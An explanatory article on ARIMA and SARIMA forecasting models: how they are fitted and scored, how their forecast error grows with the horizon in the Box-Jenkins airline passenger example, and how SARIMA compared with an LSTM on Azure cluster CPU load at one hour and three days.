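# ARIMA and SARIMA at short and long horizons: where these forecasting models lose accuracy

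## What ARIMA and SARIMA models are and how forecasts are scored

ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) is a family of statistical models for forecasting a time series, which is a set of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as monthly passenger numbers or hourly electricity use. An ARIMA model usually uses only the past values of the series and its own past errors. SARIMA is the seasonal form, for series with a pattern that repeats every day, week or year. Electrical engineers, including Norbert Wiener, used the underlying methods to filter signals in the 1930s and 1940s. In the 1970s the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins turned these methods into a systematic procedure for business and economic data, so the models are also called Box-Jenkins models (Nau, *Introduction to ARIMA models*, 2014).

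Forecasters give conflicting advice about how far ahead to trust ARIMA and SARIMA models. Many textbooks and software guides recommend them only for short horizons, but some applied studies report poor results over the next hour and good results over the next few days. Checking either claim requires a working knowledge of the models and clear definitions of "accurate", "far ahead" and "volatile".

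### The parts of the model

An autoregressive (AR) term predicts the next value from recent values. Lecture slides from the University of New Mexico's *Introduction to Time Series Analysis* use the example yₜ = 8 + 1.3yₜ₋₁ − 0.7yₜ₋₂ + εₜ. After readings of 20 and then 22, the forecast is 8 + 28.6 − 14 = 22.6. The term εₜ is the innovation, the part of an observation that the model could not have predicted one step earlier. The standard theory assumes that innovations average zero, are uncorrelated and have constant variance.

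A moving-average (MA) term predicts the next value from recent innovations, which are one-step forecast errors. Despite the name, it doesn't smooth the series by averaging. One example in the same slides is yₜ = 20 + εₜ + 0.8εₜ₋₁. If the latest observation was 2 above its forecast, the next forecast is 20 + 0.8 × 2 = 21.6. The forecast for the following step returns to 20, because a model with a single MA term carries an error forward only one step.

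Differencing replaces a series with the changes between consecutive values, so 100, 104, 109 becomes 4, 5. If the model then predicts a change of 3, the forecast is 109 + 3 = 112. Differencing is useful because AR and MA terms suit a stationary series, one whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. A series with a trend is not stationary, but its changes may be. The I in ARIMA stands for "integrated" and refers to reversing the differencing by adding the predicted changes back up.

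Three numbers summarise the combination. ARIMA(p,d,q) means p past values, d rounds of differencing and q past errors. The compact equation uses the backshift operator B, which moves a series back one step, so that Byₜ = yₜ₋₁ and a first difference is (1 − B)yₜ:

φ(B) (1 − B)ᵈ yₜ = c + θ(B) εₜ

Here φ(B) is 1 − φ₁B − φ₂B² and so on up to the power p, θ(B) is 1 + θ₁B + θ₂B² and so on up to the power q, and c is a constant. Written out, ARIMA(1,1,1) is yₜ = c + yₜ₋₁ + φ₁(yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂) + θ₁εₜ₋₁ + εₜ. With φ₁ = 0.5, θ₁ = 0.4 and c = 0, if the last two values are 104 and 109 and the last innovation was 1, the one-step forecast is 109 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 111.9.

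To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own forecasts as data and sets all future innovations to zero. The second step in this example adds 1.45, half of the previous predicted change, which gives 113.35. Each later change is half the one before, and the forecast levels off at 114.8. The AR and MA terms contribute mostly in the first few steps.

Some familiar forecasting methods are special cases of ARIMA. ARIMA(0,1,0) without a constant is a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus an unpredictable error, so its forecast at every horizon is the last observed value. The textbook chapter *ARIMA Models* proves that ARIMA(0,1,1) gives the same forecasts as simple exponential smoothing, a weighted average of past observations that gives newer ones more weight.

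SARIMA repeats the same three ingredients at the seasonal lag. Penn State's *Seasonal Models* defines seasonality as a regular pattern of changes that repeats over a fixed number of periods. That number is the seasonal period m: 12 for monthly data with a yearly cycle, 4 for quarterly data, 24 for hourly data with a daily rhythm. A seasonal difference subtracts the value one full cycle earlier, so a December figure of 130 after 120 the previous December becomes 10. The full model is

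Φ(Bᵐ) φ(B) (1 − Bᵐ)ᴰ (1 − B)ᵈ yₜ = c + Θ(Bᵐ) θ(B) εₜ

and its short name is SARIMA(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)m, where P, D and Q count seasonal past values, seasonal differences and seasonal past errors. With one ordinary and one seasonal difference on monthly data and no other terms, the forecast for next month is yₜ₋₁ + yₜ₋₁₂ − yₜ₋₁₃. If last November was 100, last December 120 and this November 110, the forecast for this December is 130: last year's November-to-December rise, on top of this year's level.

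Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, model the logarithm of monthly overseas visitors to Australia with orders (1,0,1)(0,1,2)12 and a constant. The first set of orders means the model uses the previous month's value and error, with no ordinary differencing. The second means it takes one seasonal difference and uses the errors from the same month one and two years earlier.

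### Choosing and fitting a model

The analyst or the software still has to pick the orders. Box and Jenkins's procedure starts with plotting the data and, if the swings grow with the level, applying a transformation such as the logarithm. The analyst then differences the series until it appears stationary and uses two sets of correlations to choose p and q. The autocorrelation at lag k measures how strongly values k steps apart move together. The partial autocorrelation measures the same thing after removing the influence of the steps in between. For a pure AR model with p terms, the partial autocorrelations drop to about zero after lag p while the ordinary ones fade gradually. For a pure MA model with q terms, the pattern is reversed, and the ordinary autocorrelations drop to about zero after lag q. The orders of mixed models are harder to identify this way, so in practice the analyst fits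 several candidates.

Fitting means estimating the coefficients, usually by maximum likelihood. Software searches for the values that make the observed data most probable, which comes close to minimising the sum of squared one-step errors. Finally, the analyst checks the residuals, the fitted model's errors, which should resemble noise. If they still correlate with one another, the model has missed usable information in the series, and the analyst goes back and changes the orders.

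Two people can follow this procedure and end up with different models, and it takes too long for a business with a thousand products. Hyndman and Khandakar therefore automated it in the forecast package for the R programming language, and much AutoARIMA software works similarly. Their algorithm first uses statistical tests to decide how many times to difference the series. For d it uses the KPSS test, named after Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin, which starts by assuming that the series is stationary. If the test rejects stationarity, the software differences the series and tests again, repeating until the test no longer rejects it. Older tests start from the opposite assumption and so lean towards more differencing. Hyndman and Khandakar avoid them because excess differencing harms forecasts and widens prediction intervals.

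The Canova-Hansen test can be used to decide whether a series needs a seasonal difference, by checking whether its seasonal pattern changes enough over time. The University of New Mexico slides describe a later rule. Software splits the series into trend, season and remainder, then computes the seasonal strength, which is 1 minus the ratio of the remainder's variance to the variance of season and remainder added together, or zero if that is negative. A series with a seasonal strength above 0.64 gets one seasonal difference. US monthly electricity generation has a strength of 0.94, so it gets one.

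The remaining orders come from a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. The usual choice is now the corrected Akaike information criterion, AICc:

AICc = −2 log L + 2K + 2K(K + 1)/(T − K − 1)

where L is the likelihood, K the number of estimated parameters and T the number of observations. Lower is better. In the slides' model of US consumption growth, an ARIMA(1,0,3) with a constant, K is 6 and log L is −164.8, so the uncorrected criterion is 341.6; the correction for sample size brings it to 342.1. (Hyndman and Khandakar's paper uses the uncorrected version.) The criterion cannot choose d or D, since each round of differencing changes the data whose likelihood it measures, and that is why the tests come first.

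Fitting every combination of orders is slow. With p and q up to 3 and P and Q up to 1, Hyndman and Khandakar count 480 possible models. Their stepwise search fits four starting models and keeps the best. It then tries up to seventeen close variations on that model, switches to any that scores lower, and repeats until none does. The search can miss the best model overall.

Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that, in large samples, minimising Akaike's criterion amounts to minimising the squared error of one-step-ahead forecasts. No part of the standard selection procedure optimises accuracy twelve or a hundred steps ahead.

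### Horizons, origins and benchmarks

The forecast origin is the date of the last observation the model uses, and the horizon is the number of steps from there to the value it forecasts. In a fixed-origin test, the forecaster holds back the end of the series, forecasts all of it at once and compares the forecasts with the actual values. This is quick but gives only one error per horizon, so a strike or a warm winter in the test period can decide the result. In a rolling-origin test, the forecaster repeatedly moves the origin forward, usually refits the model with the new observations, and forecasts again. With 24 months held back and forecasts from 1 to 12 months ahead, a fixed origin at the start of the test period gives one error per horizon, and a monthly rolling origin gives thirteen. Tashman (2000) recommends rolling origins for individual series because they make such tests more efficient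 and reliable.

As the forecast origin moves forward, the training data can either grow (an expanding window) or keep a constant length by dropping the oldest observations. The retail forecasting study *The cost of ensembling* (2025) used an expanding window and reports that most practitioners prefer one, especially for short series. A constant length makes more sense when the oldest data follow a pattern that has since disappeared.

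Rolling tests are easy to misread. A study may forecast two years of monthly data by predicting one month, recording the true value, predicting the next month, and so on. The test period is then two years long, but every forecast has a horizon of one month. Plots of such forecasts make a model look more accurate than it is, because even the crudest method produces a line that follows the real series one step late. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that readers mistake the small horizontal gap between the lines for accuracy and overlook the vertical gap, which is the forecast error.

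A forecast error is hard to interpret without a benchmark. The simplest benchmark is the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value for every horizon. For a random walk, no method can do better on average. Hewamalage and colleagues describe stock prices, wind speed and wind power as close to random walks, and a sophisticated model that fails to beat the naive forecast on such series adds nothing. For a series with a clear season, the appropriate benchmark is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last observed cycle, so the forecast for next July is last July's value. The choice of benchmark can determine whether a model appears accurate, because over a long horizon on seasonal data the plain naive forecast misses the whole seasonal swing and almost any model with a seasonal term will beat it.

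### Error measures

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the forecast errors, ignoring their sign. In an example from the forecasting textbook chapter *Error measures*, demand turns out to be 8, so forecasts of 10 and 6 both have an absolute error of 2. The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root, so one large error raises it more than several small errors with the same total. Both measures are in the units of the series, so they are easy to interpret for one series but can't be used to compare accuracy across series with different units, such as passengers and megawatts.

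The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the true value. It is popular because percentages are easy to understand, but it is unreliable when true values are close to zero. An error of 2 is 2% of 100 but 200% of 1, and the measure is undefined when a true value is zero. Nashold and Krishnan (2020) had this problem in *Using LSTM and SARIMA Models to Forecast Cluster CPU Usage*, where they forecast how busy the processors in 50 computing clusters would be, on a scale from 0 to 100. On one cluster that was often idle, their neural network's average error was only 5.18 points, but its MAPE was 142%. A variant, the symmetric MAPE, divides by the average of the forecast and the true value. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, and it penalises forecasts that are too low more than forecasts that are too high by the same amount.

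Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, showed that the standard measures gave infinite or undefined results on ordinary data, including monthly returns on Disney shares. As a replacement, they proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the model's MAE by the MAE of one-step naive forecasts on the training data. For seasonal series, the seasonal naive forecast can be used instead. If a series moves by 5 on average from one month to the next and the model misses by 10 on average, its MASE is 2.

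MASE can also mislead at long horizons. Its denominator is the error of a one-step-ahead forecast, which is easier to make than a forecast twelve steps ahead, so a good long-range forecast can have a MASE well above 1. The invented numbers below illustrate this for a series whose one-step naive error in training was 5.

| Horizon | Model's MAE | Naive MAE at the same horizon | MASE | Model's MAE ÷ naive MAE |
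|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 4 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 12 steps | 10 | 20 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Between the two rows, the model's error more than doubles and its MASE rises from below 1 to well above it, but its advantage over the naive forecast at the same horizon grows from a fifth to a half. Hyndman and Koehler's scaling is sound for comparing methods at one horizon, but the last column shows whether a model is still worth using twelve steps out.

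### "Short", "long" and "volatile"

A horizon of 24 steps can be a day or six years.

| Data | Seasonal period | 24 steps in calendar time | Seasonal cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 24 (a day) | 1 day | 1 |
| Daily | 7 (a week) | 24 days | 3.4 |
| Weekly | 52 (a year) | 5½ months | 0.5 |
| Monthly | 12 (a year) | 2 years | 2 |
| Quarterly | 4 (a year) | 6 years | 6 |

A forecast horizon can be measured in steps, calendar time or seasonal cycles, and each matters for a different reason. The number of steps determines how often the model uses its own forecasts as inputs. More calendar time leaves more room for conditions to change, for example through a new competitor, a recession or a pandemic. The number of cycles determines how many times the forecast repeats a past seasonal pattern. Nashold and Krishnan's "long-term" task was three days, which is 216 steps and three daily cycles in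 their data, averaged over 20-minute intervals. Economists would consider three days very short. Eighteen months is long in calendar time but only six steps in quarterly data.

"Volatile" is also a loose term. Sometimes it means that the innovations, the unpredictable parts of each new value, are large, even though their typical size stays the same over time. ARIMA can describe such a series correctly and still forecast it imprecisely. The standard deviation of the raw data is a poor guide to this kind of volatility, because a series with a large, regular summer peak varies a great deal, but a seasonal model may still predict it accurately.

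Elsewhere the word means a variance that changes over time, which statisticians call heteroscedasticity. This conflicts with the ARIMA assumption of constant variance. Taking logarithms helps when the swings grow with the level of the series, as with Australia's overseas visitors, but it does little for a financial market that alternates between calm and turbulent periods.

A series can also change level abruptly, as when a server switches off or a border closes. A lasting change of this kind is a structural break. The earlier data may give no sign of its date or size, and Hewamalage and colleagues note that no split of past data into training and test sets will reveal the damage from a break that lies entirely in the future.

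### Two pieces of advice

The standard advice is to use ARIMA only for short horizons. Forecast Pro's *box jenkins forecasting* (2020), a software vendor's guide, puts the limit at about 18 months because the models assume that future patterns will resemble current ones, which becomes less likely further ahead. The course notes *Measuring Forecast Accuracy* derive the same rule mathematically from the fact that a stationary model's forecasts converge to the mean of the series, so they carry less information about dates further in the future. In a comparison of sales forecasts, Icerman, Lorek and Abdulkader (1985), in *Time Series Models*, found that the Box-Jenkins model performed best in the short term and deteriorated over long periods.

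Nashold and Krishnan compared SARIMA with an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. By MAE, SARIMA was less accurate than the LSTM over the next hour and more accurate over the next three days. They attribute the longer-range result to the daily cycle, and they found SARIMA ineffective on clusters with random bursts or on/off behaviour. Studies like this one are the source of the rule of thumb that SARIMA tends to be weaker at short horizons when the series is volatile, and better further ahead when the season is regular.

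The textbook rule compares ARIMA's forecasts for distant dates with its forecasts for near ones, while Nashold and Krishnan compare SARIMA with a competing model at the same horizon. Both rules could hold for the same series, so testing either one requires the errors of both the model and a benchmark at each horizon.

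## Airline passengers: how forecast and error change with the horizon

Box and Jenkins's best-known example is a monthly count of international airline passengers, in thousands, from January 1949 to December 1960. The 144 values rise from 112 to a peak of 622 in July 1960. Traffic peaks every summer and dips every November, and the summer peak grows roughly in proportion to the level of traffic. Analysts therefore usually work with the logarithm of the series, which makes the seasonal swings roughly constant in size. In *Time series forecasting with neural networks*, Faraway and Chatfield (1998) fitted the standard model to both the raw numbers and their logarithms. The squared errors of the forecasts for 1960 were 34% larger with the raw numbers.

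The trend and seasonal pattern in this series are regular, and the usual model has only two coefficients, so calculating the expected error at any horizon takes a few lines of arithmetic. Two simpler models illustrate the calculation.

### Forecasts that return to the mean, and forecasts that stay put

An AR(1) model predicts from a single past value. Its forecast h steps ahead is μ + φ^h (y_T − μ), where μ is the mean of the series, φ is the coefficient on the last value (between −1 and 1) and y_T is the last observation. With a mean of 100, a last value of 120 and φ = 0.7, the forecast is 114 one step ahead, 109.8 two steps ahead and 102.4 six steps ahead. The forecast's distance from the mean shrinks by 30% with each step.

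The forecast error grows with the horizon and then levels off. The lecture notes *Forecasting with Box-Jenkins Models* derive its variance h steps ahead as σ²(1 + φ² + φ⁴ + … + φ^(2h−2)), where σ² is the variance of the innovations. As h increases, this sum approaches σ²/(1 − φ²), the variance of the series itself. The share of the variance that the forecast explains is 1 minus the ratio of the two, or φ^(2h). For φ = 0.7, the share is 49% one step ahead, 24% two steps ahead and 1.4% six steps ahead. For a more persistent series with φ = 0.9, it is 28% at six steps and 8% at twelve. Once the share is near zero, a forecast fifty steps ahead is about as accurate as one twenty steps ahead, and neither is better than quoting the average.

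Setting φ to 1 gives a random walk, whose forecast stays at the last value. Its error variance is hσ², so its standard error grows without limit, in proportion to the square root of h. The standard error is about 3.5 times the one-step error at 12 steps and 6 times at 36.

### How the constant and the differences set the long run

In ARIMA models generally, the constant c and the number of differences d decide the shape of the long-range forecast. R-bloggers' *Constants and ARIMA models in R* lists the limiting shapes, and the same list applies to seasonal models with d + D in place of d.

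| Differences (d + D) | Long-run forecast if c = 0 | Long-run forecast if c ≠ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Zero | The mean of the data |
| 1 | A constant level set by the last few observations | A straight line whose slope is the average past change |
| 2 | A straight line whose level and slope depend on the last few observations | A quadratic curve |

When one of the differences is seasonal, the forecast adds a repeating seasonal pattern to the level, line or curve in the table.

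The table matters most for trends. Hyndman and Khandakar's model of visitors to Australia has one seasonal difference, no ordinary difference and a constant, so its long-run growth is the average growth over the whole sample. The airline model has one difference of each kind and no constant, and its long-run growth depends mostly on recent years. A boom at the end of the data therefore raises the airline model's forecast growth for every future year but barely changes the growth rate in the Australian model. Adding a constant to a model with two differences produces a quadratic trend, which is rarely believable, so there is good reason to leave it out.

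### What the airline model forecasts

The model that Box and Jenkins fitted is SARIMA(0,1,1)(0,1,1)12, and statisticians now simply call it the airline model. With yₜ as the logarithm of the passenger count, it is

(1 − B)(1 − B¹²) yₜ = (1 − θB)(1 − ΘB¹²) εₜ

Box and Jenkins put minus signs in front of the MA coefficients, so θ = 0.4 here is −0.4 in the notation of the previous section. SAS's software manual *ARIMA Procedure*, which uses this series as its worked example, estimates θ at 0.402 and Θ at 0.557, each with a standard error of about 0.08. The round values 0.4 and 0.6 simplify the arithmetic and change the results little.

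For next month, the model starts from this month's value and adds the change between the same two months a year earlier. It then corrects for past innovations by subtracting 0.4 of the latest one and 0.6 of the one from the target month last year, and adding back 0.24 of the one from the month before that. These corrections reduce how much the forecast repeats last year's one-off events. If a strike cut passenger numbers last May, that month's innovation was large and negative, and subtracting 0.6 of it keeps most of the strike's effect out of this May's forecast.

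From the fourteenth month on, every innovation in the formula lies in the future and is set to zero. Each log forecast then equals the previous month's log forecast plus the change in logs between the same two months a year earlier, so every month's forecast is the same percentage above the forecast for that month a year before. If the forecast for the first July is 600 and the implied growth is 10%, the forecasts for the next two Julys are 660 and 726, and every other month also rises by 10% a year.

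The one-month forecast draws on the latest observation and its forecast error, while the twelve-month forecast relies on the estimated seasonal pattern and trend. At 24 and 36 months, the model repeats the first year's pattern, scaled up once and then twice, so these forecasts add no information about the seasonal pattern.

### How the error builds up

A forecast error h steps ahead is a weighted sum of the innovations that arrive in the meantime. The weights, usually written ψ (psi), measure how strongly one innovation moves the series j steps later:

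error at horizon h = ε_(T+h) + ψ₁ε_(T+h−1) + … + ψ_(h−1)ε_(T+1)

The innovations are uncorrelated, so the cross terms vanish and the error variance is σ²(1 + ψ₁² + … + ψ²_(h−1)). For an AR(1) model, ψⱼ is φ^j, which gives the sum in the lecture notes, and for a random walk every ψⱼ is 1.

Dividing the moving-average polynomial by the differencing polynomial gives the airline model's weights. The non-seasonal part, (1 − 0.4B)/(1 − B), expands to 1 + 0.6B + 0.6B² + …, and the seasonal part, (1 − 0.6B¹²)/(1 − B¹²), expands to 1 + 0.4B¹² + 0.4B²⁴ + …. Multiplying the two expansions gives weights of 0.6 at lags 1 to 11, 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 at lag 12, 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 at lags 13 to 23, 1.24 at lag 24 and 1.08 at lags 25 to 35.

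If traffic this month is 10% above its forecast, the model raises its forecasts for the next eleven months by about 6%, for the same month next year by about 10%, and for the eleven months after that by about 8.4%. The surprise changes the model's estimates of the level, the season and, slightly, the growth rate. The change in the growth rate contributes most to the error at long horizons, because it adds another 0.24 to the weights every year.

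The SAS manual reports an innovation variance of 0.001369, so the standard error is 0.037 in logarithms, or about 3.7%. Multiplying this standard error by the weights gives the following.

| Months ahead | Sum of squared weights | Standard error relative to one month ahead | Standard error in logs | 95% interval around the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.037 | −7% to +8% |
| 12 | 4.96 | 2.23 | 0.082 | −15% to +18% |
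| 24 | 13.72 | 3.70 | 0.137 | −24% to +31% |
| 36 | 28.09 | 5.30 | 0.196 | −32% to +47% |

The intervals are asymmetric in passenger numbers because they are symmetric in logarithms. Chatfield (1998) points out in *Prediction Intervals* that converting the limits back to passengers preserves their stated probability, but converting the point forecast makes it biased. Software can correct this bias, though forecasters rarely apply the correction.

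Chatfield also warns against the popular shortcut of multiplying the one-step variance by h, which is correct only for a random walk. For the airline model, the shortcut puts the error at twelve months at 3.46 times the one-step error, over 50% above the true 2.23. By 48 months it slightly underestimates the error, giving 6.93 times the one-step error instead of 7.03. The gap widens from there because the uncertain growth rate keeps compounding.

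### Growing error, lasting advantage

By this arithmetic, the airline model becomes steadily less accurate as the horizon grows, as textbooks warn. The published series is enough to check whether its accuracy also falls relative to the alternatives. The next table compares the model's standard error, calculated by formula, with the actual root mean squared error of two naive forecasts. It uses each December from 1949 to 1959 as a forecast origin, dropping the last one or two where the data run out. All figures are in log points, or hundredths of a natural logarithm. Small values are close to percentages, but 40 log points is a rise of 49%.

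| Months ahead | Target month | Airline model (formula) | No-change forecast (measured) | Seasonal naive forecast (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January | 3.7 | 3.4 | 13.4 |
| 7 | July | 6.6 | 39.7 | 13.4 |
| 12 | December | 8.2 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 24 | December | 13.7 | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| 36 | December | 19.6 | 35.2 | 35.2 |

The model's error grows more than fivefold as the horizon lengthens from one month to 36, but its accuracy relative to the no-change forecast does not steadily worsen. One month ahead, the two are equally accurate because January traffic happens to resemble December's. Seven months ahead, the no-change forecast uses December's figure to predict the July peak, and its error is six times the model's. At one, two and three years, the model's error is still only 55 to 62% of the no-change forecast's.

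The season explains only part of this. At 12, 24 and 36 months, the no-change forecast uses the right month of the year and is less accurate only because it ignores traffic growth of about 12% a year. At the horizons in between, it also misses the season. The seasonal naive forecast gets the season right at every horizon. The model's advantage over it is greatest one month ahead, when the model's error is little more than a quarter as large. From one year onwards, the model's error is roughly the same 55 to 62% of the seasonal naive error.

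The comparison somewhat favors the model, because the model's column comes from a formula that assumes the model is correct and uses coefficients that SAS estimated on the whole series. The other two columns contain observed errors.

### Forecasting 1960

Faraway and Chatfield fitted the airline model to the first 132 months and forecast 1960 twice, first all twelve months at once from December 1959, then one month at a time, adding each true value before forecasting the next. They kept the coefficients fixed throughout. The table shows root mean squared errors in thousands of passengers, converted from their sums of squared errors. The 1960 average was 476 thousand passengers a month. The two naive rows are calculated from the published series.

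| Method | Whole year from December 1959 | One month ahead, updated monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Airline model | 18.1 | 19.0 |
| Same differences, no MA terms | 42.4 | 23.9 |
| Linear regression on lags 1, 12 and 13 | 16.3 | 20.6 |
| Neural network on lags 1 to 4 | 220.8 | 29.3 |
| Seasonal naive | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| No change | 103.0 | 53.2 |

The second row shows the effect of dropping the two MA coefficients. Without them, every surprise passes in full into the next eleven months and doubled into the year after, and the formula gives an error at twelve months of 3.46 times the one-step error instead of 2.23. Dropping the MA terms raises the error by about a quarter one month ahead and more than doubles it over the whole year, so comparing the two models only on next month's figure would miss most of the difference.

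The neural network in the fourth row used only the last four months as inputs, so it had no data from a year earlier. Its one-month forecasts were mediocre, and when its own forecasts were used as inputs to predict the whole year, its error was twice that of repeating December's figure. Plain regression on the three lags that the airline model's differencing combines (1, 12 and 13 months) did slightly better than the airline model over the year and slightly worse month by month. Using those three lags is what matters on this series. Faraway and Chatfield also found seasonal exponential smoothing about as accurate as the airline model.

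In the first row, the airline model forecast the whole year from December more accurately than it forecast each month with fresh data, although in theory the error should more than double by the twelfth month. Averaged over horizons 1 to 12, the formula predicts an error of about 6.4% of traffic, and the actual figure was 3.8%. Faraway and Chatfield remark that this will happen occasionally. Such luck isn't surprising given the model's weights, because an innovation in January shifts the errors of all the later months together. Twelve forecasts from one origin are therefore closer to one or two independent tests than to twelve.

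Faraway and Chatfield then moved the origin back six months and forecast the last 18 months instead. The airline model's error barely changed, at 18.4 thousand. A neural network with 13 weights, which had matched the airline model in the first test with an error of 17.6 thousand, now had an error of 100 thousand. The airline model's similar errors from the two origins are better evidence for it than either figure alone, though the two test periods share twelve months.

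### Passenger data from four US airlines

Ming, Bao and colleagues (2014), in *Multistep-Ahead Air Passengers Traffic Prediction with Hybrid ARIMA-SVMs Models*, report error separately for each horizon, using data for American, Delta, Southwest and United from January 1990 to December 2001. They held back the last 48 months for testing and fitted ARIMA models with Hyndman and Khandakar's automatic procedure. The ARIMA forecasts missed by 22% on average one month ahead, 26% at twelve months and 31% at 24. A support vector machine, a machine-learning method that fits a flexible curve to past values, missed by 7%, 10% and 11% at the same horizons.

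Those ARIMA figures are hard to believe. The standard deviation of the four series averages about 20% of their means, so a 22% error one month ahead is about as large as the spread of the data. The MASE at one month is 10, when an automatic procedure that minimises one-month errors should produce a value near 1 or below. Between one month and 24, the error grows by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 3.7 for the airline model. A large, fixed mistake in the set-up, combined with ordinary forecast error, would produce this pattern. The test period also includes the collapse in US air travel after September 2001, but that affected only the last four of its 48 months. The study has no naive benchmark that might show whether the figures are wrong, and it is poor evidence about ARIMA at any horizon.

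### Why the published intervals are too narrow

The 95% intervals for the airline model account only for error from future innovations. They assume that the coefficients are exact, the orders are correct and the future continues the past. Intervals of this kind contain fewer than 95% of later values. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* reports that nominal 95% intervals from exponential smoothing models contained between 71% and 87% of later values, and ARIMA intervals are based on the same kind of calculation.

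It is less obvious how much each omission matters, but ignoring uncertainty in the coefficients usually matters least. The chapter *Forecasting* in Box and Jenkins's textbook treats the model as known exactly, on the ground that estimation errors matter little unless the series is short. Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997), in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, tested this with simulated seasonal series from a known ARIMA process, so that only the coefficients were uncertain. They measured how often the usual intervals contained the true value, as a percentage of the nominal rate. For quarterly data, this figure fell from 88% one quarter ahead to 78% at eight quarters. Allowing for estimation error by simulation raised these to 97% and 88%.

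Monthly data showed no such decline. The usual intervals reached 82% of their nominal coverage at one month, 77% at six and 88% at 24. The length of the series mattered more, with the figure averaging 76% for 36 months of data and 90% for 72. The airline series has 144 months, so Box and Jenkins's assumption is reasonable for it.

Estimation error can still change the width of a distant interval. The airline model's Θ does not affect the width in the first twelve months, because the seasonal weights begin only at lag 12. At 36 months, moving the SAS estimate of Θ up or down by two standard errors changes the multiplier on the one-step error from 5.5 to 4.8 or 6.2.

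The choice of orders can affect forecast intervals far more than estimation error does. An AR(1) model with φ = 0.95 and a random walk look almost identical over a few years of monthly data and give nearly the same forecast for next month. Twelve months ahead, their standard errors are 2.7 and 3.5 times the innovation standard deviation, and 36 months ahead they are 3.2 and 6.0 times. Chatfield describes a real case in which a stationary model and a differenced one fitted the same data about equally well. The differenced model's intervals were wider by much more than estimation error could explain, and they proved more realistic after the series rose sharply. Chatfield also cites an exercise in which the statistician David Draper compared the 1990 forecasts of ten econometric models of the oil price, using data up to 1980. No model's interval contained the actual price. Draper estimated that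 the uncertainty remaining after a forecaster has chosen one model was only about a fifth of the total.

The usual way to expose this optimism is to compare errors inside and outside the sample, but growth in the series can distort the comparison. Chatfield cites the airline data as an example in which errors on new data were typically about twice as large as errors on the data used for fitting. For the airline model, the error was 19.0 thousand passengers in 1960 and 9.5 thousand in the fitted years. But traffic in 1960 was 1.7 times its average over the fitted years, so the error as a share of traffic rose only from about 3.4% to 4.0%. Most of the apparent doubling therefore comes from growth in the series.

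No formula of this kind accounts for changes in the process itself, such as the oil shock of 1973, and Chatfield thinks no method of computing intervals is likely to cope with them. He still prefers the standard formula for its simplicity, with its assumptions stated, but he prefers 80% or 90% intervals to 95% because the assumption of normally distributed errors is least reliable in the extreme tails. For the airline model at 36 months, an 80% interval runs from 22% below the forecast to 29% above it.

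## Cloud computing load: worse at one hour, better at three days

Airline traffic follows nearly the same seasonal pattern every year. Server load may follow the time of day just as closely, or it may jump from idle to full within minutes. Cloud companies want forecasts an hour ahead so they can start or release machines before demand changes, and forecasts over several days or more to help them decide what equipment to buy.

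For a Stanford machine-learning course project, Nashold and Krishnan tested SARIMA and an LSTM at one hour and three days ahead. A Microsoft researcher gave them 15 days of minute-by-minute processor (CPU) use from the 50 clusters in the company's Azure cloud. The clusters are labeled with US state abbreviations that are unrelated to their locations. They averaged the data over 20-minute intervals, which left 1,080 values per cluster, and held back the last three days for testing.

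The KPSS test showed no need to difference most of the series, so they left differencing out of their SARIMA model. They chose the other orders on a sample of clusters at hourly spacing, because one fit on the 20-minute data took about 40 minutes. SARIMA(1,0,1)(2,0,1) scored best on Akaike's criterion, but (1,0,1)(3,0,3) forecast better, so they used it for all 50 clusters. This model combines the latest value and error with the values and errors from the same time on each of the three previous days. The LSTM took the last six values (two hours) as input and forecast the next three.

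| Method | MAE, one hour | MAE, three days | MAPE, one hour | MAPE, three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMA | 5.38 | 8.64 | 67% | 529% |
| LSTM | 3.49 | 10.6 | 49% | 196% |
| Mean of the training data | 9.73 | 10.51 | 158% | 576% |

SARIMA's MAE was 54% larger than the LSTM's at one hour and 18% smaller at three days, mostly because the LSTM got worse. SARIMA's error grew by about 60% between the two horizons, while the LSTM's tripled and ended slightly above the error from forecasting the training mean.

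The LSTM probably did worse than SARIMA at three days because its input covered only two hours, which left out the load at the same time the day before. Faraway and Chatfield's worst neural network had a similar problem when it forecast airline traffic from only the last four months, without the same month a year earlier. Nashold and Krishnan blame the LSTM's training batches, which covered only about 35 hours each. They don't explain how a network built to forecast one hour produced a three-day forecast. Under either explanation, SARIMA looks strong at three days partly because the LSTM had so little information about the daily cycle.

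The ranking at three days also depends on the error measure. By MAPE, the LSTM beat SARIMA by a wide margin. MAE is the better measure for clusters that are often idle, but a result that reverses under MAPE is weak evidence for a general rule.

### One test hour

Nashold and Krishnan tested SARIMA from a single forecast origin, which at the one-hour horizon gives three values per cluster, all from the same hour of the same day. They tried to test it from other origins but gave up because of the computing time. The LSTM took only about 30 seconds to train, and they scored it over a window that slid across the test data, which allows roughly 200 forecasts per cluster. SARIMA's 5.38 therefore describes one hour, while the LSTM's 3.49 is an average over busy and quiet hours. If SARIMA's test hour was unusually hard to predict, it would look worse than the LSTM even if the two were equally good.

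Results for individual clusters can depend heavily on the hour tested. On cluster IA, SARIMA's error was 2.24 and the simple benchmark's was 0.53, while on WV SARIMA's was 1.08 and the benchmark's was 3.09. On ND, SARIMA's error was 4.56 over the one-hour test and 1.11 over three days, and the benchmark's results were similar. The one-hour test has only three consecutive readings per cluster, too few to tell whether a large error comes from a poor model or an unusual hour.

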